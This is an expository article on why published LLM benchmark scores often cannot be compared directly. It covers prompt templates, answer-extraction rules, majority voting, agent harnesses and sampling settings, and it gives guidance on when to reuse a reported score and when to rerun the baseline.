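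Rewording the question itself still has some effect on strong models. *CombEval* (2026) compared counting problems written in a standard template with natural-language versions of the same problems. Average accuracy was similar for both, but gpt-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Gemini 3 Flash model each solved a noticeable number of problems in one version but not the other. The newest and strongest models were more consistent. Damaged text affects models more than clean rewording does. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

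## Finding out how a published score was obtained

Papers usually print the benchmark's name and the number of examples next to a score, but often leave out the rest of the prompt. Mai and Liang (2024) complain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that many model papers give outsiders too little detail to recreate the prompts. They reran 25 models on MMLU with nearly identical five-example prompts and compared the results with the developers' figures. For 18 models, the two scores were within 2 points. The other seven scored 2.2 to 5.0 points lower in the rerun, and six were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An undisclosed prompt is therefore often harmless, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether it is harmless in a particular case.

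### One benchmark, four prompts

The same benchmark can be run with different prompts. For example, Epoch AI collected four different prompt templates for GPQA Diamond. The programs they come from also differ in the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question.

| Program | Required answer format | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
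| lm-evaluation-harness | None | Yes | None | 0.0 |
| simple-evals | Last line is "Answer:" and a letter | Yes | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | Final answer is one of the four letters | No | None | 1.0 |
| openbench | Last line is "Answer:" and a letter | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The openbench template is the simple-evals template without the instruction to think step by step. For a model that doesn't reason unless asked, its absence is the difference most likely to change the score.

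The answer format could affect any model's score. The lm-evaluation-harness template doesn't require a format, so the extraction rule has to find the answer in whatever the model writes. The blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* (2025) describes a run of GPT-4o-mini on 448 GPQA questions with a step-by-step prompt from the harness. The model scored 12% with a lenient extraction rule and 0% with a strict one, although guessing would score about 25%.

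The simple-evals program can give different models different prompts. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 generally get the "helpful assistant" message, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a much longer one, and reasoning models get none. Temperature mostly affects how much the score varies from run to run.

The name of the program does not identify the prompt. The lm-evaluation-harness has fifteen GPQA tasks, covering five ways of prompting for each of three question sets. In Inspect Evals, a UK government library of benchmarks, *GPQA* has a setting that switches chain of thought on or off without changing the task name.

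### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in its paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted the code that the benchmark's creators released. Hugging Face then tested eight models with both programs and with HELM.

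The original code, HELM and the harness all put five solved examples before each question, and the wording of their prompts was almost the same. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added "Choices:" before the options. HELM and the harness, unlike the original code, wrote "Question:" before the question.

The programs differed more in how they read the answer. Write $x$ for the prompt, $V$ for all the tokens the model knows, and $a_{c,i}$ for the $i$-th token of option $c$ written out in full, with its letter and its text. The three programs took these as the model's answer:

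$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Original:}\quad & \arg\max_{c\in\{A,B,C,D\}} P(c\mid x)\\
\text{HELM:}\quad & \arg\max_{t\in V} P(t\mid x)\\
\text{Harness:}\quad & \arg\max_{c\in\{A,B,C,D\}} \sum_i \log P(a_{c,i}\mid x,a_{c,1},\dots,a_{c,i-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM took the most probable token from the whole vocabulary, so a model got no credit if its top token was an irrelevant word such as "Zygote", even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, so the model had to predict a whole phrase instead of choosing a letter.

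| MMLU score (%) | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original code and HELM agree to within 2.4 points for every model. Compared with the original code, the harness lowered LLaMA 65B by 14.8 points, raised GPT-NeoX 20B by 7.1, and put Falcon 40B in first place. No fixed correction could convert one column into another, because the gap between LLaMA 65B and GPT-NeoX 20B changes by almost 22 points between the original code and the harness.

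Hugging Face did not vary the prompt wording and the method of reading the answer separately. But the original code and HELM also differed slightly in wording and still agreed, so the harness's scores probably differed mainly because it scored complete answers. Volunteers later rewrote the harness's MMLU task to follow the original code and match its scores. A harness score for MMLU therefore also depends on the software version.

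### Reconstructing the protocol

The first step is to trace the number to whoever measured it. The table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* includes scores that OpenAI copied from other developers, and it lists the prompt for each as "unknown". The table gives Llama 3.1 70B an MMLU score of 82.0. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists two scores for the 70B model, 83.6 with five examples and 86.0 with chain of thought. The 82.0 is the five-example score of the older Llama 3 70B. The table's score for Llama 3.1 405B, 88.6, is the chain-of-thought score. Anyone who copied the Llama rows would probably be mixing two model versions and two prompts.

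The next step is to identify exactly which model was tested. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls the Llama 3.1 models "Llama 3" throughout. For the 8B chat model, a reader who misses this shorthand could get the baseline wrong by 7.7 points, since Meta lists 65.3 for Llama 3 and 73.0 for Llama 3.1 on MMLU with chain of thought. Some published scores belong to models that outsiders cannot run. Mai and Liang give the PaLM 2 and GPT-4 papers as examples, because Google and OpenAI tested private internal versions.

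The set of questions also needs checking. GPQA comes in an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and the Diamond set of 198. Meta used the main set for Llama 3.1. OpenAI switched from MATH to the 500-question MATH-500 when it released o1, but listed scores from both in one column. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on those 477 could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved.

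The other settings are often scattered over several documents.

| What to find | Where it usually is | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template and examples | Released outputs, configuration file, appendix | Take the template from the software version in use at the time, and label it a guess |
| System message | Released outputs, code that calls the model | Check the program's default for that particular model |
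| Temperature and other sampling settings | Configuration file, evaluation notes | Assume the program's default, and label it a guess |
| Number of attempts | Evaluation notes, caption of the results table | Check whether a single run could produce the score |
| Token limit | Configuration file, evaluation notes | Look for released replies that stop in mid-sentence |
| Extraction rule and scoring | Code | Score the released replies again and compare the totals |

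Released outputs are the best evidence because they contain the text the model received. For each MMLU subject, Stanford HELM (2024) publishes separate files with the run's settings, requests, predictions and statistics for each question. A paper's description of its prompt can omit a line break or a system message, but a request log normally includes both.

The number of attempts can be ambiguous even when a developer reports it. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page clearly states that the company samples each of the 198 questions five times at a temperature of 0.6 and reports the share of all 990 replies that are correct. Another team might also sample five replies but score only the majority answer. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right on each try, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority answer is right 68% of the time.

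When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared MMLU scores obtained with different prompting methods, a well-known mismatch that Mai and Liang recount. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with an ordinary five-example prompt, while Gemini Ultra's 90.0% came from a method that samples many chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote if enough of them agree. With the ordinary prompt and no vote, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which turned its 3.6-point lead into a 2.7-point deficit.

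If the number of attempts isn't stated, you can sometimes tell from the score that there was more than one. A single run on GPQA Diamond can only give a whole number of correct answers out of 198. The top scores in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) include 95.45% and 95.20%. The first is 189 correct answers, but the second is halfway between 188 and 189, so it must be an average over more than one run.

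Rerunning a benchmark may not show how a published score was obtained. *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* tries to reproduce the 40.2% that OpenAI reports for GPT-4o-mini. The model scored 33.5% on the main set with a plain prompt and 35.7% with chain of thought, and the paper leaves open which set OpenAI used. A score of 40.2% could be 180 of the 448 main-set questions, or an average over several runs on Diamond. The second is more likely, because Epoch AI lists OpenAI's simple-evals among the programs for running Diamond.

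The exact software version is worth finding, but it may not be enough to reproduce a published score. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's forum, the user win7785 asked for and received the version of the harness behind the rankings. With that version, LLaMA 7B scored 35.6% on MMLU, where the leaderboard had shown 38.3%.

When the published documents don't explain how a score was obtained, the remaining option is to ask the people who ran the test. In the forum thread *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user tested two Gemini models with simple-evals and got scores 3 to 4 points below the 82.8% and 86.4% that Google reported. The user asked Google whether it had used a different prompt, tools or the best of several replies. Any of these could explain the gap, and so could chance if the user ran each model only once.

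### Two attempts to reproduce Meta's scores

*Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results* (Feinn, 2024) describes an independent developer's attempt to reproduce Meta's MMLU score of 73.0 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He first got 67.0, using a prompt without examples and comparing the model's probabilities for the four answer letters.

One possible cause was the averaging method. Meta averages the scores of the 57 subjects, so a subject with few questions counts as much as one with many. Feinn calculated both this average and the average over all questions for his first run, and they differed by only 0.4 points. After he reorganised his code so that he could inspect the prompt, the average over all questions was 66.7, almost the same as before.

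He then tried a prompt inside the chat template with an instruction to give only an answer, and the score fell to 61.0. When he went back to a plain prompt with the original MMLU wording, which introduces the questions as multiple-choice questions about a named subject, the score rose to 68.3. That was his best result, and he never closed the remaining 4.7-point gap.

Meta's documents suggest why. The model card lists two MMLU scores for this model, 69.4 with five examples and 73.0 with chain of thought and no examples. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* gives the output limits as 10 tokens for the first score and 1,024 for the second. Feinn cites these limits and correctly infers that Meta let the model write freely, but the prompts behind his reported scores contain no instruction to reason. He also adopted the original MMLU wording because Meta mentions it, but that passage is about Meta's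 base models.

Meta published the prompt along with the model's outputs. In a copy of these outputs, *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evals no replay*, the question appears inside the chat template, followed by instructions that let the model answer simple problems directly and give a numbered-step format for complex ones. The prompt also tells the model to end its response with a sentence naming the best answer, and its own last line is "Let's think step by step." The temperature is 0.

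The fairer target for Feinn's answer-only runs would have been 69.4, only 1.1 points above his best score. The *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page from vLLM, which develops a program for running models, reports 68.7 with five examples. Meta's two prompts differ by 3.6 points, which could account for most of the gap Feinn could not explain. He says he also tried chain of thought but gives no score for it, so it is unclear whether Meta's exact prompt would have closed the gap.

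An attempt to reproduce the same model's GSM8K score went better. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model's page, tanliboy reported getting 77.0% from the harness, while Meta had published 84.5%. Another user pointed out that Meta had used eight examples, and someone from Meta suggested other changes.

| Set-up in lm-evaluation-harness | Examples | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 5 | 77.0 |
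| Default prompt | 8 | 77.8 |
| Chat template, with the examples as earlier turns | 5 | 82.3 |
| Chat template and a prompt in Meta's style | 8 | 85.4 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the last one is consistent with Meta's. The three extra examples made no clear difference under the default prompt. The chat template added about 5 points, and then changing both the wording and the number of examples added another 3.

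A matching score is still weaker evidence than a released prompt. Different protocols can give the same score, and somebody who tries enough of them will match the published one by chance. Nominally identical settings can also give different scores. vLLM reports a GSM8K score of 72.9% for this model with the chat template and five examples given as earlier turns in the conversation, over 9 points below the 82.3% in the table. The two tests used different programs to run the model, and perhaps different versions of the harness.

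### Findings that rule out a direct comparison

Any of these findings is reason enough not to read the gap between two scores as a difference between the models:

- The scores come from different question sets, such as GPQA's main set and GPQA Diamond.
- One score comes from a majority vote or the best of several replies, and the other from single replies.
- Only one prompt asks for reasoning, and at least one of the models does not reason by default.
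- One program compares the probabilities of the answer options, while the other extracts an answer from written text.
- Only one model had tools, such as web search or a program for running code.
- Nobody outside the company can identify or run the version of the model that it tested.
- The prompt behind the published score is unknown.

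## When a published score can be reused

A researcher who knows how somebody obtained an old score still has to decide whether to copy it or run the old model again. Copying is sound under four conditions:

- Both scores come from the same version of the benchmark.
- Both teams used the same evaluation protocol.
- Both teams put similar effort into elicitation.
- The gap between the scores is far larger than known prompt effects.

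Published scores rarely meet all four conditions in full. If the gap between the two models' scores is larger than any plausible prompt effect, a published score can still be reused despite small differences in protocol or effort, as long as both models were tested on the same questions.

The decomposition of a reported gap makes this trade-off exact. Let $G$ be the reported gap, and suppose the difference in protocol moves a score by at most $E$ points in either direction. The reported gap is the matched gap plus the prompt effect, so

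$$
G-E\;\le\;\text{matched gap}\;\le\;G+E
$$

Suppose a new model scores 80, the copied baseline is 68 and $E$ is 5. The matched gap is then between 7 and 17 points, so the new model is ahead. If the baseline is 77, the matched gap is between −2 and 8, so either model could be better. Random error widens both ranges. If the protocols are identical, $E$ is zero, and even a small gap is meaningful if it exceeds the random error.

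### Why copying can be better than rerunning

Reusing a published score saves the cost of a run. It can also give a more accurate baseline, because developers know how to run their own models. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, were 23 points lower through the standard programming interface than through the company's own. An outsider using the standard interface would have published a baseline that was far too low.

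Reruns can also fail. For the launch of Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, Google tested rival models itself on several olympiads and programming contests for which it found no published scores. It dropped Claude Opus 4.6's results on two olympiads because the model had returned empty responses, and GPT-5.2's results on the programming contests because of repeated timeouts. Meta left out Grok 4.2's score on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding buttons on a screen, because it suspected that the model gave its coordinates in a different format.

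Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* (2026) warns that the company's tools and system prompts may not suit other developers' models. For most benchmarks, Meta therefore reports either the rival developer's published score or its own measurement, whichever is higher. Taking the higher of two noisy scores raises the baseline slightly, which makes a lead over it more credible but may exaggerate a deficit. For coding and agent benchmarks, Meta uses the published score and runs its own test only if there is none.

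Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, defends copying on similar grounds. He thinks a published score can be preferable to a rerun under an unfamiliar or badly tuned set-up, if the source is clear and the protocol is the same. He objects to unequal effort, such as comparing the new model at its highest reasoning level with older scores obtained at a lower one.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

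A well-known example of a misleading copied score is Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 in December 2023. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators give for human experts. It credited a "new benchmark approach" that let the model think more carefully about difficult questions. On its product page, Google set this score beside GPT-4's published 86.4% and noted the different prompting techniques in a footnote.

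In their account of the mismatch, Mai and Liang compare the models under the ordinary five-example prompt. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also includes the fourth score, which Google obtained by running GPT-4 with the new method through OpenAI's API.

| MMLU score (%) | Five examples, single answer | 32 sampled chains of thought | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 90.04 | +6.34 |
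| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 87.29 | +0.89 |
| Matched gap (Gemini Ultra minus GPT-4) | −2.7 | +2.75 | +5.45 (interaction) |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both models are tested under the old protocol, and Gemini Ultra leads by 2.75 when both are tested under the new one. MMLU has so many questions that chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The headline lead of 3.64 points came from comparing Gemini Ultra's score under the new protocol with GPT-4's score under the old one. That comparison overstated Gemini Ultra's lead under the new protocol by less than a point, but it didn't show that Gemini Ultra trails under the old one.

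The new method has an unusual step. When too few of the 32 chains of thought agree, the model falls back on the single answer it finds most likely without any reasoning. An appendix to *Gemini* gives separate results for the parts of the method:

| MMLU score (%) | Single most likely answer | 32 chains of thought, no fallback | 32 chains of thought with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
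| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 87.3 | 87.3 |

Gemini Ultra leads only with the fallback, which added 5 points to its score and nothing to GPT-4's. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model, which was fair to GPT-4. But it had developed the method while working on Gemini, and nobody had put the same effort into finding a method that suited GPT-4. Using the same protocol for both models therefore does not guarantee equal elicitation.

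Microsoft made that effort the week after Google's announcement, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft proves that GPT-4 can beat Google Gemini Ultra*. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* applied Medprompt, a prompting strategy the company had developed for medical questions, to all of MMLU. Medprompt combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with 5 calls and 89.56% with 20. The team then added simpler prompts and a rule, partly controlled by GPT-4, for choosing between the answers, which raised the score to 90.10%, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra.

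That margin is far too small to rank the models, and the two sides had again used different protocols. But the reply showed that a few days of work on the prompt could add 3.7 points to GPT-4's published score, slightly more than the lead Google had claimed.

Part of the improvement could have come from a newer model, since Microsoft used GPT-4 Turbo, the November 2023 version. This probably made little difference on MMLU. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) reports that OpenAI later published 86.5% for GPT-4 Turbo on that benchmark. The newer model seems to have made a large difference on MATH, where Microsoft reported 68.4% for GPT-4 without examples, while Google had measured 52.9% with four examples and cited an earlier published figure of 50.3%. Chan read Microsoft's code and found no elaborate prompting behind its higher scores, only the newer model.

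All three MATH scores were available under the name "GPT-4" when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Anthropic reported 60.1% for its own model and 52.9% for GPT-4. Chan attributes Anthropic's GPT-4 scores to OpenAI's release a year earlier, but the 52.9% is identical to Google's measurement. Claude 3 Opus leads by 7.2 points against that baseline and trails by 8.3 against Microsoft's. Anthropic noted in a footnote that Microsoft had reported higher scores.

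In another of Chan's examples, OpenAI launched GPT-4o and reported its MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with a chain-of-thought prompt, alongside rivals' scores obtained without one. Under the rivals' protocol, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. Chan concludes that readers can usually trust large gaps between models, but that differences in method often outweigh small gaps.

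Even two scores labelled "5-shot" may not be comparable. In Google's table, the smaller Gemini Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU with five examples, against 70% for GPT-3.5. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) reports an independent test in which Gemini Pro did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on most MMLU subjects. The version of GPT-3.5 may have differed as well as the protocol, and either change could be enough to reverse a 1.8-point lead over a copied score.

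### Launch tables in 2026

Copying published scores is still normal practice. Like Google, Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from developers' published results or public leaderboards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Even scores for a company's own models can come from different evaluators. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, Google measured Gemini 3 Deep Think itself but took the score of its older Gemini 3 Pro from Scale AI's leaderboard.

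Four developers released models in early September 2026, and Marie traced the scores that appeared in more than one of their launch tables. Google took Claude Opus 5's 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, directly from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's table both list scores of 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

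Anthropic's document supports Marie's reading. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists 44.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 51.8% for Opus 5, while Anthropic's runs gave 42.0% and 52.3%. The numbers in OpenAI's table match Anthropic's runs, so they probably didn't come from the leaderboard.

Combining scores from different launch tables can be seriously misleading. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page and Anthropic's document both list scores for the same two models, and on some benchmarks those scores differ widely.

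| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit (%) | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, all or nothing (%) | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 | 31.4 |
| AutomationBench, business workflows (%) | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, business workflows (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2, office work (rating) | Claude Opus 5 | 1824 | 1824 |
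| GDPval-AA v2, office work (rating) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1711 | 1710 |

The two companies' GDPval-AA scores agree, probably because both used the same public leaderboard. On AutomationBench, Meta's figures are 23.4 points higher for Opus 5 and 27.1 points higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. Marie suspects that the companies used different benchmark revisions, agent harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring.

Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 49.6% on AutomationBench. It trails Opus 5 by 0.7 points in Meta's table, but would appear to lead by 22.7 points if compared with Anthropic's figure for Opus 5. Both companies rank the older models in the same order, with Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. When two scores come from the same table, a protocol difference that raises both by roughly the same amount mostly cancels out of the gap between them.

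At launch, the scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, were 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Marie points out that these scores, combined from separate tables, look like a leaderboard although no single experiment produced them. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about one and a half tasks. Meta's table also gives the older Opus 5 a score of 74.0%, which would put it 6.6 points ahead of Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's summary table. Anthropic attributes some of Fable 5.1's failures to hidden tests that reject valid solutions, but a difference in protocol could also contribute.

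### Why agent harnesses make the problem bigger

Most of these disagreements concern agent benchmarks. The harness supplies the tools and controls what happens when the model's memory fills up, how long it may work and whether it can retry after an error. Each choice can affect every later step of a task, so a small difference early on can determine whether the model finishes.

A change of harness alone can move a score on SWE-bench Verified by as much as 15%. Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest single influence on overall performance on that benchmark, and finds that it matters most for weaker models. A strong new model's lead over a weaker baseline can therefore look larger than it is when the new model runs in a good harness. Marie cites an older result in which developers of the SWE-agent harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

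Published agent scores can be reused if all the models were run in the same harness. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google measured its own models and copied the other scores from the public leaderboard, but it included only results from the benchmark's default harness. For SWE-Bench Pro, it ran Gemini in an internal version of its own harness, Antigravity, so other models' published scores are much less comparable with Gemini's.

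Anthropic checked its Terminal-Bench 4.0 set-up by running Opus 5 and Fable 5 in Claude Code, the harness used for their leaderboard entries. The scores were within 2.5 points of those entries, a difference Anthropic regards as noise. This makes the leaderboard a reasonable source of scores for other models tested in Claude Code. The check does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3%, which came from OpenAI's harness, Codex. Still, each model ran in its own developer's product, which arguably makes the effort behind the scores more equal even though the protocols differ.

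For reasoning benchmarks the main lesson concerns tools, because developers now often report the same benchmark with and without them. Anthropic's results on Humanity's Last Exam show what happens if somebody copies from the wrong row:

| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 |

Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools and by 1.4 points with them. But a table that compared Fable 5.1's score without tools to Opus 5's score with tools would make Opus 5, the older model, appear to lead by 2.7 points.

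### Where published scores hold up

Published scores have been quite reliable on GPQA Diamond, a simpler benchmark. The table gives the full results of Epoch AI's comparison on this benchmark. For Mistral Large, the published score comes from a third party and was endorsed by Mistral.

| GPQA Diamond (%) | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
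| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

The eight models are in the same order in both columns, so copying the published scores would have given the same ranking as rerunning all eight models. This is partly luck, since several neighbouring models are within a point of each other.

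Developers' own scores may still have a small upward bias. Six of the seven are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. This could be chance, but Epoch AI's test is not very good at detecting such a bias. Much of its standard error comes from the small number of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so that part of the error should mostly cancel, and the uncertainty about the difference is probably smaller than the test assumes.

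The two largest differences are for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, which are not reasoning models. That fits the evidence that reasoning models are less sensitive to the prompt, although two models are too few to confirm it. Epoch AI warns that its findings may not apply to other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond needs no tools and has short answers that a program can easily check, so evaluators have fewer ways to differ than on AutomationBench.

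### Choosing between reuse and a rerun

The choice depends on how much is known about the two protocols and how wide the gap is.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Same benchmark version, same documented protocol and similar effort | Reuse the score |
| Same benchmark version, only minor known differences in protocol, and a gap clearly larger than those differences could cause | Reuse it with a warning that names the differences, and claim only which model is ahead |
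| A gap that the differences could explain | Rerun the baseline |
| An unknown prompt, or a major difference such as voting, tools or a request for reasoning | Rerun the baseline |

Minor differences include a reworded instruction or a slightly different temperature. For reasoning models on question-and-answer benchmarks, 5 points is a cautious value for $E$, since the largest difference in Epoch AI's table is just over half that. By that standard, it is safe to report Grok 4's published lead of 38.9 points over Mistral Large on GPQA Diamond from copied scores, but not its lead of 1.1 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Epoch AI's own runs confirmed that order.

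Small models, models that don't reason by default, and agent benchmarks with different harnesses need a much larger margin. For these, an experiment on a similar model is a better guide than any fixed number. If no such experiment exists, no value for $E$ is defensible, and rerunning the baseline is safer.

A copied score may be good enough to show roughly where a new model stands, but a claim to have beaten the best existing model needs stronger evidence because it depends on the gap between two particular scores. Google made such a claim in its headline for Gemini Ultra, and because only one of the two scores used voting, the rule requires a rerun. Google had done one, and could have reported GPT-4's score from it, 87.3%, instead of the copied 86.4%.

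Before reusing a leaderboard's scores, researchers can rerun one or two of its models, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench, and see whether they get the listed scores. This takes less work than rerunning every model. A clear mismatch means that the protocols differ in a way that affects scores. A match is encouraging but not conclusive, because a protocol difference that barely affects one model may affect another more. The rerun models should therefore resemble the most important baseline, especially in whether they reason by default.

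Sometimes a rerun is impossible because the developer has withdrawn the old model. Chan gives the example of code-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model that outside researchers can no longer test. The published score can then still appear in the table as background, with its source and protocol, but a small gap does not justify claiming that the new model is better.

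## Rerunning the baseline

When a published score isn't good enough for a comparison, researchers have to rerun the old model. A single run with the new prompt is enough for a matched comparison, but its result is hard to trust on its own. If the old model scores below its published figure, researchers can't tell from that run whether the new prompt suits the model badly or the set-up is faulty.

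### Filling the four cells

A full rerun takes three steps. As before, $A$ is the new model, $B$ is the old one, $p_1$ is the new prompt and $p_2$ is the prompt used for the published baseline.

1. Run $B$ under $p_2$ and check that the result matches the published score.
2. Run $B$ under $p_1$.
3. Run $A$ under $p_2$.

The new model's developers already have $S(A,p_1)$, so these runs complete the four cells and give the matched gap under each prompt.

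The first step is to check that the set-up can reproduce a known score, because otherwise there is no reason to trust the new scores it produces. How close the match should be depends on the number of questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a mismatch of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, but one of 10 points needs an explanation. Without this check, a rerun of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with the default prompt in lm-evaluation-harness would have given a baseline 7.5 points too low. If the rerun scores clearly above the published figure, the published baseline was too low and the rerun is the fairer one to use.

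Only the prompt should change between the first two steps, but sometimes the token limit has to change too. For example, a prompt that asks for reasoning won't work with the 10-token limit that Meta set for direct answers. In that case, $p_1$ and $p_2$ each stand for a prompt together with its limit, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

Suppose the new model scores 70 under its own prompt, and the control has reproduced the old model's published score of 65. The paper's results table would look the same for every row below.

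| New model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | Matched gap (old prompt, new prompt) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 | +5, +5 | The new model is ahead, and the prompt makes no difference |
| 65 | 70 | 0, 0 | The models are level, and the prompt produced the whole gap |
| 60 | 75 | −5, −5 | The old model is ahead, and the new prompt adds 10 points to both |
| 60 | 65 | −5, +5 | The order depends on the prompt, so report both gaps |
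| 70 | 55 | +5, +15 | The new model is ahead, but something about the new prompt hurts the old one |

In the first three rows the interaction is zero, so one extra run would have been enough, though nobody could have known that beforehand. Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 followed the fourth pattern on MMLU. The last row is the most worrying because its 15-point lead flatters the new model. Researchers should read a sample of the old model's wrong replies before reporting that lead. If many contain the right answer in a format that the extraction program doesn't recognise, the old model's score of 55 reflects the program's failures more than the model's ability.

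### When the old model is no longer available

If the developer has withdrawn the old model, only the third step is possible. It still gives the matched gap under the old prompt, as long as the old evaluation protocol is fully documented.

If the baseline model is no longer available, another model from the same paper can serve as the control, since papers usually report several models under one protocol and one of the others may still be available. If the set-up used for the new model reproduces the substitute's published score, the new model's score is probably close to what the original set-up would have given. A later model with a similar name is not a suitable substitute, because its scores can be very different, as those of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were on MATH.

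Running the new model with the old prompt measures the gap between the models under that prompt only. The old model might have gained more from the new prompt than the new model did, and nobody can now test this. The result therefore supports only the claim that the new model is ahead under the old prompt.

If the old prompt is unknown as well, researchers can run the new model under several prompts that the original team might plausibly have used. A new model that beats the published score under all of them is probably better, at least on that benchmark. If it beats the score under only some of them, the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

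### How a rerun can understate the baseline

Faults in a rerun tend to lower the score, because they turn correct answers into missing or garbled ones and seldom do the reverse. For example, a wrong or missing chat template lowers the score of most instruction-tuned models. Researchers also have more reason to look for a fault when their own model does badly than when the baseline does.

A short token limit cuts replies off before the answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit for three small reasoning models on three maths benchmarks and found that scores depended heavily on it, especially on problems that need long solutions. Giving both models the same limit isn't automatically fair, since the one that reasons at greater length loses more answers. Counting the replies that stop at the limit shows how many were cut off. A higher limit won't make all of them correct, though, because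 Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that longer replies were more often wrong even when the model had finished them.

Which temperature to use is less obvious. Many evaluators choose 0 because it makes results easier to repeat. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1, average accuracy varied by up to 15 points, and the best scores generally came at higher temperatures. Changing top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its most probable next tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend finding the best settings for each model and keeping them fixed across tasks.

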